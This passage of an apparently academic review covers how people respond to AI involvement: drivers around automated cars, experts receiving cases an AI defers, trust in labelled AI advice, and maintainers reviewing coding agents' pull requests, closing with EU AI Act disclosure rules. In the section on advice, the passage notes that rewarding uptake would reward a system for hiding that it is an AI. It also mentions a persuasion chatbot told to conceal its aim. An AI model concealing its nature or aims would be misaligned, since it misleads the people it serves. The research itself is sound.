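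The Waymo cars also had 18 actual contacts, one of them during the 65,000 miles driven without an operator. Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind in 14 of the 18, but in only one of the 29 simulated contacts. Part of the reason is surely that an operator can steer away from a car ahead but can do little about one approaching from behind, so rear-end collisions happen while other kinds are avoided and end up in the simulation. But the same pattern would appear if the modelled drivers stopped behind a braking Waymo car more reliably than real drivers do, and the published counts can't rule this out.

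### Biases in simulated traffic and safety records

Reddy, Raju and colleagues estimated how much a traffic forecast changes if it takes drivers' reactions to automated cars into account. They fitted models of merging behaviour to data from the simulator experiment with recognisable and disguised cars, and used them to simulate a junction where 200 human-driven cars an hour try to join a main road carrying 600 cars an hour. When 75 percent of the main-road traffic consisted of recognisable, less defensive automated cars, the median wait was about 167 seconds. A forecast that assumed people treat these cars like any others gave about 95 seconds. When the same cars were disguised, the two forecasts differed by less than 4 percent.

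The long waits arose because drivers in the experiment were reluctant to pull out in front of the recognisable cars. That reluctance was only marginally significant, and Soni and colleagues found the opposite on a real road, where drivers pulled out more readily. A forecast that ignores whether drivers can recognise the cars could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on what local drivers think of them.

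The cut-in data suggest that a training or testing simulator that copies gaps from human traffic will usually give the automated car too much room after a cut-in, but will also produce too many gaps under 5 metres. A driving model that has learned only from human drivers will predict the same pattern. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars add a buffer of at least 2 metres. But if people cut in because the car leaves so much space, a longer buffer might lead to more cut-ins. Recordings of automated cars in traffic would show how people respond, but only to the software driving at the time.

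Safety records from cars with operators also may not predict how safe empty cars will be, because other drivers may be able to see a person at the wheel and might behave differently around an empty car. Participants in the Dutch experiment said the driver's presence reassured them, which may be why the negative description had so little effect.

Driverless cars remove the need to simulate takeovers by an operator in the car. Their collision counts reflect how people actually behave around them, so the counts are a good guide to whether the roads are safer with these cars, but a poorer guide to whether the software drives better than a person. If a driverless car is hit from behind less often than human-driven cars are, it may brake more smoothly, or the drivers behind it may be keeping their distance because they see nobody in it. In the second case, the advantage could fade as people get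 used to driverless cars.

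## Human experts who receive the cases an AI passes on

An expert who receives an AI's hardest cases oversees the AI and may also act differently because of it, whereas the drivers around a robotaxi may respond to it but have no part in overseeing it. A radiologist might read a scan differently because she knows that a program passed it on, because it is her ninetieth difficult scan of the day, or because a program has been reading most of the scans for months.

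### The standard loss and its fixed expert

A system that defers usually has two parts. A classifier assigns each case to a category, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", and a rule either accepts the classifier's answer or passes the case to a person. Researchers call the training of these two parts learning to defer. For a case $x$ with correct answer $y$, write $h(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $m$ for the expert's. The rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it doesn't. The standard loss, in the form that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) give in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, is the team's expected error rate:

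$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The best rule passes a case on whenever

$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{y'} P(y' \mid x),$$

which means whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best possible guess from $x$. If that guess is right 70 percent of the time and the expert gets 80 percent of such cases right, the case goes to the expert.

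Training can't minimise this loss directly, because a tiny change to a neural network usually changes none of its answers. A common substitute treats "pass it on" as one more category and trains the network to choose it for cases the expert answered correctly.

The probability of the expert's answer, $m$, is assumed to depend only on the case, $x$. Because it doesn't depend on $r(x)$ or on what she did earlier in the day, she is assumed to answer the same way whether or not a program has passed her the case. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, describe the standard problem in the same way, with fixed experts and training only for the part that chooses among them. This assumption lets developers use labels that experts gave before the system existed. Earlier studies tested deferral on such labels, from people who did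 not know they would be working with an AI.

### Telling people that the AI deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this knowledge matters. The researchers used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, where wind or heat often triggers the shutter and about seven pictures in ten show no animal. An AI scored each picture for the presence of an animal, and the system passed pictures with scores in an uncertain middle range to people. The researchers chose that range using volunteers' old labels. With it, people would review about 1 percent of the pictures and spend at most 3 hours a month instead of 302.

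They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 pictures that the system had deferred. Every participant saw 20 pictures under each of four conditions:

| Message with the picture | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages in the paper. The AI's own accuracy on these pictures was 50 percent because the researchers chose equal numbers of pictures that it got right and wrong.

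People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Seeing the prediction alone raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. The loss was probably larger than the gain because the pictures the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Participants were close to guessing on those pictures and easier to sway, whereas most already agreed with the AI when it was right, so its prediction could change few answers.

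The reason the deferral message helped is less clear. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took it as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long people took. Some of the 3.5-point difference could also come from participants relaxing on pictures without the message. Nobody told them that the system had deferred all 80 pictures, so they may have assumed the unmarked ones were easy. The message might help less in a workplace where experts see only deferred cases, because they would have no unmarked cases to compare them with.

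Two specialists who took the same survey also did better when they knew about the deferral, although their results otherwise differed somewhat from the crowd's. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same message would help with other data or in other kinds of teamwork. But the experiment does show that $P(m = y \mid x)$ can change with what people know about the AI's part, even when the pictures are the same.

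A developer could include the message "the AI deferred" in the training. In the framework of Montreuil and colleagues, the system chooses both an expert and a piece of information to show that expert, and each combination has its own error rate. They designed it for information such as retrieved documents, but this message could be one of the options. The developer would then need labels from experts who had seen the message, which old records don't contain.

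### Promised and actual accuracy

Even an expert who ignores the AI will usually score lower on deferred cases, because they are harder. In the old Serengeti labels, individual volunteers were right 96.1 percent of the time, while participants in the experiment were right 58.4 percent of the time without any message. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had picked half of the participants' pictures because the AI got them wrong, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the pictures probably account for most of a gap this large.

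This difference in the cases does not violate causal neutrality, and the standard loss can account for it, because $P(m = y \mid x)$ is the expert's accuracy on cases like $x$ rather than her overall accuracy. But old records may contain few cases like the deferred ones, and a developer who uses her overall accuracy instead will overstate how well she will do on them.

Suppose an AI decides 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 95 percent of them right. It passes the other 200 to an expert who scored 90 percent on the original mix of cases. The developer promises an accuracy of

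$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 94\%.$$

On the deferred cases, the expert scores only 75 percent, so the team actually achieves

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 91\%.$$

If the AI would have got 80 percent of the deferred cases right, its overall accuracy without the expert would have been 92 percent. The developer expected the expert to raise accuracy by two points, but she lowers it by one.

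To fix this, the developer needs to know why she scored 75. Suppose her old labels include these same 200 cases, and she got 82 percent of them right when they were scattered among easier ones. Then 8 of the missing 15 points come from the mix of cases, and the other 7 from a change in the expert. Using 82 percent in the standard loss would give an estimated combined accuracy of 92.4 percent. That is closer to the truth but still higher than the AI's accuracy alone, so the system would continue to defer cases that the AI should handle. Only labels that the expert gives while working with the system can reveal the other 7-point drop.

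### Fatigue

Tiredness is one reason for such a change. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study in which the share of cancers radiologists caught fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 continuous readings. Tiredness can also lower accuracy on simple tasks. In a public set of image labels, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

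Deferral could reduce or increase an expert's fatigue. If she receives a fifth of the cases, she has less to do, but she no longer gets easy cases between the hard ones. Her old labels reflect how tired she was when she gave them, which may be quite different from how tired she gets when handling deferred cases.

### Loss of skill

An expert may also get worse because she practises less or comes to rely on the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced software for marking suspicious growths on the screen in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three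 months before its introduction and the three months after.

Before, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so a decline within a few months would be striking.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists time trends, season and the mix of patients as possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The later group also included more men, though, who have more adenomas than women. After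 adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31 percent lower odds of detecting an adenoma. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The decline might reflect a loss of focus or motivation rather than skill. According to Scientific American, the study's authors think doctors who use such tools all the time may become less motivated and less focused without them. A doctor who has lost concentration may recover much faster than one who has lost the ability to spot a flat growth. Yuichi Mori, one of the authors, told the magazine that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

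Mori also took part in a newer study that did not find this effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using detection software. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
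|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The rise that remained among the inexperienced doctors nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last period.

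The Norwegian result weakens the case for a rapid loss of skill but isn't conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. This study also compared successive periods without a control group, and it counted growths by size instead of examining them for adenomas. The software did not help the experienced doctors, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

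In both countries, doctors still carried out every examination. Under deferral, the expert doesn't see the cases the AI keeps, so she might lose more practice than these doctors did, though neither study tested this.

Fatigue and loss of skill both violate the human half of causal neutrality, because they make the expert's answer depend on who decided the earlier cases. Deciding cases gradually tires her, but she gets no practice from the ones the AI decides, so a developer who sends her very few cases to prevent fatigue may leave her out of practice.

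### Deferral rules for an expert who changes

Mou and colleagues let the expert's accuracy change over time. They replace $P(m = y \mid x)$ in the deferral rule with $P_t(m_t = y \mid x)$, where $t$ is the position of the case in the session. The classifier stays the same, because the right answer to a case doesn't depend on when it appears in the session.

One version of the system learns a separate deferral rule for each position. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next and takes as input whether the expert's last known answer was right. During use, the system has this information only for cases it deferred.

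The researchers simulated experts on a standard set of small photographs, with accuracy that followed the curves of three real annotators. The ordinary method got 90.4, 91.5 and 93.9 percent of the photographs right, and the recurrent version got 93.7, 93.7 and 94.8 percent. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, but each annotator had given only 200, so the smallest gain could be chance. The recurrent version also raised the average AUROC on chest X-rays from 0.792 to 0.837, but for that test the researchers had exaggerated the expert's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

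Most of the gain came from learning the usual course of a session. When the researchers withheld all feedback about the expert's answers, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert had an unexpected bad spell. But a system that has stopped deferring gets no answers from the expert, so it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

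In these simulations, the expert tires at the same rate whether the system passes her every case or none. Zhang and colleagues make her fatigue depend on the deferrals. Their workload $\rho$ starts at 0 and rises by 1 each time the expert decides a case, so it is simply the number of 1s in the query record. After a short warm-up, her accuracy falls along the curve

$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_{\text{mid}})}},$$

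where $k$ sets how steep the decline is and $\rho_{\text{mid}}$ is the workload at which she is halfway down. In a session of 100 cases, one of their example experts starts at 90 percent, reaches 100 percent after 5 cases, drops to 85 percent after about 38 and ends up near 70 percent.

When each deferral tires the expert, the decision to defer should also take into account how well she will do on later cases. Suppose she gets 95 percent right on her first 40 cases of the day and 70 percent after that. The AI would get 80 percent right on the morning's 40 moderately difficult cases and 50 percent on the afternoon's 40 hard ones. A rule that compares current accuracies sends her all 80 cases, and she gets $38 + 28 = 66$ right. If the AI handles the morning cases and she handles the afternoon ones, the team gets $32 + 38 = 70$ right.

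Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the deferral rule by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded every correct answer and required the rule to keep the expert's share of the cases within set limits. They compared methods by averaging accuracy over every possible split of the work between AI and expert. On photographs in 100 categories, their method scored 74.0 percent and the best earlier one 71.0. On three other sets of images, the gains were between 0.9 and 1.5 points. When the methods had trained on the same pattern of fatigue, the advantage was 5 points with an expert who tired rapidly and less than 1 point with one who hardly tired.

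These gains come from simulated experts who never recover during a session and find every case equally tiring. Their accuracy also doesn't depend on how hard a case is, nor does that of the simulated experts Mou and colleagues used. The experiments therefore leave out the ordinary drop in accuracy on harder cases, which accounted for 8 of the 15 missing points in the example above. Neither paper tests what happens when experts gradually lose skill over months or react to knowing that the AI deferred.

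### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Once a system is running, its owner may want to know whether passing cases on improves the answers. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat this as a question about potential outcomes. Let $T(0)$ be 1 if the AI's answer to a case is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define $T(1)$ the same way for the expert's answer. The effect of passing the case on is $T(1) - T(0)$.

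If the owner can still run the AI on the deferred cases, both outcomes are available for each of them, and the average effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,T(1) - T(0) \mid \text{deferred}\,].$$

In the example above, this is $75 - 80 = -5$ points. Multiplying this effect by the share of cases deferred gives the change in the whole system's accuracy, $0.2 \times (-5) = -1$ point. A large effect on the deferred cases can therefore change overall accuracy only slightly. When Palomba and colleagues had a system defer the 10% of tweets that most needed a person, human labels were 29.5 points more accurate than the AI's on those tweets, but overall accuracy rose by only about 3 points.

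The owner can also calculate the effect of deferring separately for different groups. On a set of chest X-rays, deferring improved accuracy by up to 26 points for male patients, but the improvement for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant.

Sometimes the AI's answers to the deferred cases are missing, for instance because running it is expensive or the owner won't share them with an outside auditor. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just either side of a cutoff. Many systems give each case a score $K$ for how much it needs an expert, and defer it if the score reaches a threshold $\kappa$. A case that barely reaches the threshold is much like one that barely misses it, except that the expert decides the first and the AI the second. With $T$ for whether the team's answer was right, the estimate is

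$$\tau_{\text{RD}} = \lim_{k \downarrow \kappa} \mathbb{E}[T \mid K = k] \;-\; \lim_{k \uparrow \kappa} \mathbb{E}[T \mid K = k].$$

If the expert gets 75 percent right just above the threshold and the AI gets 80 percent right just below it, the effect of deferring at the threshold is −5 percentage points. A negative effect is a reason to defer fewer cases and a positive effect is a reason to defer more, so the effect should be near zero at the best threshold. In a test with artificial data, the estimate was −36 points when the AI kept 20 percent of the cases and +49 points when it kept 60 percent. The system was most accurate when the AI kept between 40 and 50 percent. On real data, most estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because few cases lie close to a threshold.

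Without further assumptions, the estimate applies only to cases near the threshold. It is also valid only if the average accuracy of both the AI and the expert would change smoothly across the threshold if each handled the cases on both sides. Palomba and colleagues see no reason for the AI's accuracy to jump there. But they warn that the expert's might if she tries harder on cases she knows the AI deferred, and they cite the Serengeti experiment as evidence that she could. Their own tests can't show whether this happens, because the human answers in their real data came from existing labels.

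Whether extra effort matters depends on the question. The expert's accuracy just above the threshold is her accuracy on deferred cases, including the effects of any extra effort or fatigue. A hospital can use that figure to decide whether the system should keep deferring such cases, but not to tell whether the AI is an improvement on doctors working alone. Suppose the figures from the example hold at the threshold, so that the AI gets 80 percent of these cases right, while the expert gets 75 percent right when the AI defers them but got 82 percent right before the AI arrived. The comparison makes the AI look 5 points better than the doctor, when it is 2 points worse than the doctor used to be.

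Palomba and colleagues recommend checking whether an unusual number of cases fall just above or below the threshold, which might mean that someone has manipulated the scores. They also recommend checking that features such as a patient's age do not jump at the threshold, and that accuracy does not jump at arbitrary scores elsewhere. These checks can detect differences between the cases, but not a change in the expert that occurs only when the AI defers.

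The framework also assumes that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on who decided the others. Fatigue violates this assumption, and the error matters most when the owner acts on the estimate. Suppose an expert receives 200 cases a week and is 5 points more accurate than the AI at the threshold. The owner lowers the threshold and sends her 20 more a week, expecting one extra correct answer. If the added work lowers her accuracy by one point across all her cases, she gets two more of the original 200 wrong, and the team does worse overall.

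## Messages, advice and code that people know came from an AI

When a hospital's system selects which cases to pass to a doctor, it also determines which patients hear from a doctor and which hear from a program. Patients may care about the difference, like the travel agency's client who quits because a program sent the message. Researchers can measure this response by giving everyone the same words and changing only the stated author.

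### Advice and sympathy in the same words

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) describes a study in which 2,280 people read four short exchanges, each with a patient's medical question and a reply. ChatGPT had drafted every reply and a physician had checked it. Some participants read that a physician had written the replies, others that an AI had, and others that the two had worked together.

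In the first of two studies, participants rated the AI-labelled advice as less reliable than the physician-labelled advice, on average by 0.28 standard deviations ($d = 0.28$). This means a random person in the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person in the AI group about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label had no effect. Participants also rated the AI-labelled advice as less empathic, by a similar amount, but the label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

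In the second study, participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved ($d$ of at least 0.31). Naming a physician as the AI's partner didn't make them more willing. But participants were imagining someone else's illness. When they could save a link to the service, 19.3 percent of the physician group and 18.5 percent of the AI group did so. Saving a link is weak evidence about following advice, though it was the study's only measure of behavior.

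A later American experiment gives a similar result. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, attributed the same advice to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Their 1,502 participants rated, on a four-point scale, whether the patient should take the advice. The average was 3.36 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Whether the advice sounded intuitive mattered more, with averages of 3.40 for intuitive advice and 3.12 for counterintuitive. People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, so the effect of a label depends partly on the reader.

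Patients may even think less of a human who uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults were less willing to book an appointment with a physician who was said to use AI, even if it was only for administrative work.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as coming from a human. Those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI help also gave lower ratings, although nobody had suggested this to them.

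To compare the label's effect with that of the text, researchers have to vary both. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* did so with relationship advice, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the second of its two experiments, 500 participants saw the stated author on every page. They preferred GPT-4's advice ($d = 0.53$) and also preferred advice with a human label ($d = 0.26$). Only the second preference violates causal neutrality, since the first is a response to different words. In the first experiment, the label had no significant effect, but the analysis excluded almost a third of the original participants because they couldn't recall their instructions. When the labels in that experiment were honest, GPT-4's advice scored 3.91 out of 5 and human advice scored 3.64. Disclosure can therefore lower the rating of an AI's advice and still leave it above the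 rating of human advice.

Studies that rely on people's guesses about authorship are harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians could not tell AI-written psychological advice from an expert's, yet 93.55 percent preferred the advice they believed was the expert's. They may have been biased against advice they thought came from an AI, or they may have assumed that the better advice came from the expert.

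A different problem arises when a support service lets users choose between a human and an AI, because ratings of the AI would come mainly from the people most open to it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants picked whether a human or an AI would respond. They mostly picked humans, but rated the AI's responses higher when they did pick it.

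### When a label makes no difference

Labels have had much less effect on political persuasion. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one message for each of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some of the 1,601 American participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't name an author to the rest. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label. That difference could easily be chance, but the 95 percent confidence interval includes a reduction as large as 2.9 points, almost a third of the average effect. The rise was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label.

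In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had a chatbot talk live with 1,500 British adults and try to persuade them to support a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

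In this experiment, at least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. They learned nothing new from the label, so the experiment can't show whether they would have responded differently to a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations were similarly persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

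The measured effect of an AI label also depends on what researchers measure. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), participants in one experiment rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. People may call an AI's argument weak and still change their minds. Labels did affect belief in two experiments with AI-generated images, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. They reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and the intention to share the images by somewhat less.

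*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) gives the best overall estimate, combining 440 results from 76,142 participants. The average in its published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, is $d = -0.21$, a mild preference for humans. The average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020. It was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78, and the publications end in 2023, when most people had little experience of chatbots.

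### Labels and the messages around them

A label on one message can also change how people read the others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Participants trusted a host less when the profile was attributed to AI, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Similarly, research on warnings about disputed content has found that items without a warning become more credible because others carry one.

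Comparing labelled with unlabelled messages in the same feed can exaggerate the penalty for an AI label, because labelling some messages can also raise readers' ratings of the others. Suppose readers would rate every message 3.6 if none had a label. When the AI's messages are labelled, readers rate them 3.4 and the human-written ones 3.7. The gap is 0.3, but the label lowered the ratings of the AI's messages by only 0.2. The other 0.1 comes from higher ratings for the human-written messages.

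People can also suspect that an AI wrote something when it has no label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines such suspicions in Amazon reviews, where readers usually cannot check who wrote a book.

### Customers who learn that the caller is a chatbot

In *Machines vs. Humans*, a field study published in 2019, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent and customers ended the calls sooner. The drop in purchases was smaller if the disclosure came late in the call or the customer had used AI before.

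A newer field experiment found a much smaller effect. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) worked with a truck-sharing platform whose voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers. Drivers were about 11 percent less likely to respond when the chatbot identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call. They were 5.6 percent more likely to respond when its speech included interjections and filler words, which still improved results when the chatbot also identified itself.

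This is not a close replication, because responding to a dispatcher is a smaller commitment than buying something, and truck drivers who want work have a reason to stay on the line. The effect went in the same direction in both experiments, but 80 percent would be a poor forecast of its size for a chatbot today.

In debt collection, an early call from an AI can still affect repayment after a human takes over. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay. Switching to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers called first by AI had still repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

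In the terms of Definition 11, the borrowers' later behaviour may depend on earlier marks in the query record. However, the human callers also spoke differently from the AI, so the calls differed in more than their labels. Borrowers may feel more bound by a promise to a person, or the human callers may have been better at getting promises.

### Who reviews an agent's code, and who merges it

In open-source software, a contributor proposes a change as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it. Maintainers can often tell that an AI wrote the code. The AI agent may have its own account, or the commit message may end with a line, called a "trailer", that names the agent as co-author. The wording of the description and the style of the code can also reveal this.

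On average, maintainers accept agent-assisted changes less often than human ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that they accepted 83.8 percent of agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0 percent of human ones, after similar review times. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a comparison of pull requests from the same contributors and projects, in which maintainers also merged those made with Claude Code less often. Because the contributors were the same, their reputations can't easily explain that difference.

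The gap can be much wider. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and humans' changes meant to make software faster, in five repositories where the same maintainers handled both. They merged 41 percent of the agents' changes, almost all by an agent called Devin, and 80 percent of the human ones. In a larger set of repositories, agents' changes were approved less often, but once approved they were as likely as human ones to be merged. If maintainers do treat agents differently, they seem to do so before approving a change, not after.

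Reviews of agents' code also differ from reviews of human code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and humans in the same repositories and found that agents' pull requests rarely had only human reviewers. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on humans' pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

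| Measure | Agents' changes | Human changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 83.8% | 91.0% | *On the Use of Agentic Coding* |
| Merged, same maintainers | 41% | 80% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Reviewed by humans only, among reviewed changes | 8% | 25% | *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* |

These studies compare groups of code changes. None keeps the code the same, as the medical experiments do with the advice, so they can't separate prejudice against agents from worse code or harder tasks.

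Differences among agents suggest that the code and the task matter a lot. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five AI agents. Maintainers merged 82.6 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex and 43.0 percent of those by Copilot. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came within an hour, and half of those on Copilot's came within 13 hours. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), maintainers accepted 92 percent of Codex's changes to documentation, and across agents they accepted maintenance work more readily than new features and bug fixes.

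Some code changes fail because nobody follows up on them. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a pull request by Devin that received one automated review within two minutes. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. A human contributor might have asked the maintainers to take another look. Any difference in outcome would then come from what the contributor did, rather than from how the maintainers reacted to who the contributor was.

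The automated review in this case came from a maintainer's personal account. In that repository, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had such a comment, and on 162 it was the only comment from anyone but the author. A researcher who counted comments by account name would mistake these AI reviews for human ones.

Data on how often merged changes are later reverted would help explain the gap in acceptance. If maintainers held agents to a stricter standard than people, they should, other things being equal, have to revert a smaller share of the agents' merged changes. If they had to revert the same share, the agents' lower acceptance rate might reflect weaker code.

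### Accurate advice that people don't follow

The standard loss for deferral measures whether an answer is right, but advice to a patient helps only if the patient acts on it.

Suppose an AI's advice is right 90 percent of the time and a doctor's 85 percent. Patients follow 70 percent of the AI's advice and 80 percent of the doctor's, whether or not it is right. The share of patients who get good advice and follow it is then

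$$0.90 \times 0.70 = 63\% \text{ with the AI}, \qquad 0.85 \times 0.80 = 68\% \text{ with the doctor}.$$

A system that compares only accuracy keeps these cases for the AI, and fewer patients benefit. The AI would have to be right 97 percent of the time to match the doctor.

The answer changes again if following wrong advice does twice as much harm as following right advice does good, and ignoring advice does neither. The AI's advice is then worth $0.70 \times (0.90 - 2 \times 0.10) = 0.49$ per patient and the doctor's is worth $0.80 \times (0.85 - 2 \times 0.15) = 0.44$, so the AI is the better choice. A developer therefore can't correct for the label just by lowering its estimate of the AI's accuracy, and needs to know how the advice affects patients.

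The follow rates in this example are invented, and real ones are scarce. Reis et al. and Landrum et al. measured opinions about hypothetical patients. The closest match in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* is an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but not when the advice was labeled.

Some patients may never ask for an AI's advice. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* cites a study by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26 percent of people signed up for a diagnosis by an AI and 40 percent for one by a human.

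In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice more highly when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a radiologist. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will discount AI advice just because its patients do. All the advice in the experiment was correct, so it doesn't show whether physicians would also trust an AI's mistakes more than a radiologist's.

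A program that learns from doctors' records will misjudge how often patients follow its own advice. In the example, 80 percent of patients in the records followed their doctor's advice, but only 70 percent will follow the program's. If developers reward a system whenever someone takes its advice or merges its code, they also reward it for hiding that it is an AI.

### What the law requires

Hiding the author would restore neutrality in the narrow sense of Definition 11, because people can't respond to what they don't know. In the European Union, this is often illegal. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that its duties don't depend on how risky the system is. The law firm Cobalt explains that an amendment in July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but left this date in place. Three of the duties matter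 most here:

- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI. The Act makes an exception where this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
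- Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose it. As ComplianceHub explains, this duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A voluntary code of practice, finalised in June, lets companies show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. *AI Disclosure in Customer Service* (Gomez, 2026), a software vendor's guide, lists California, Utah and Maine among the American states with their own rules.

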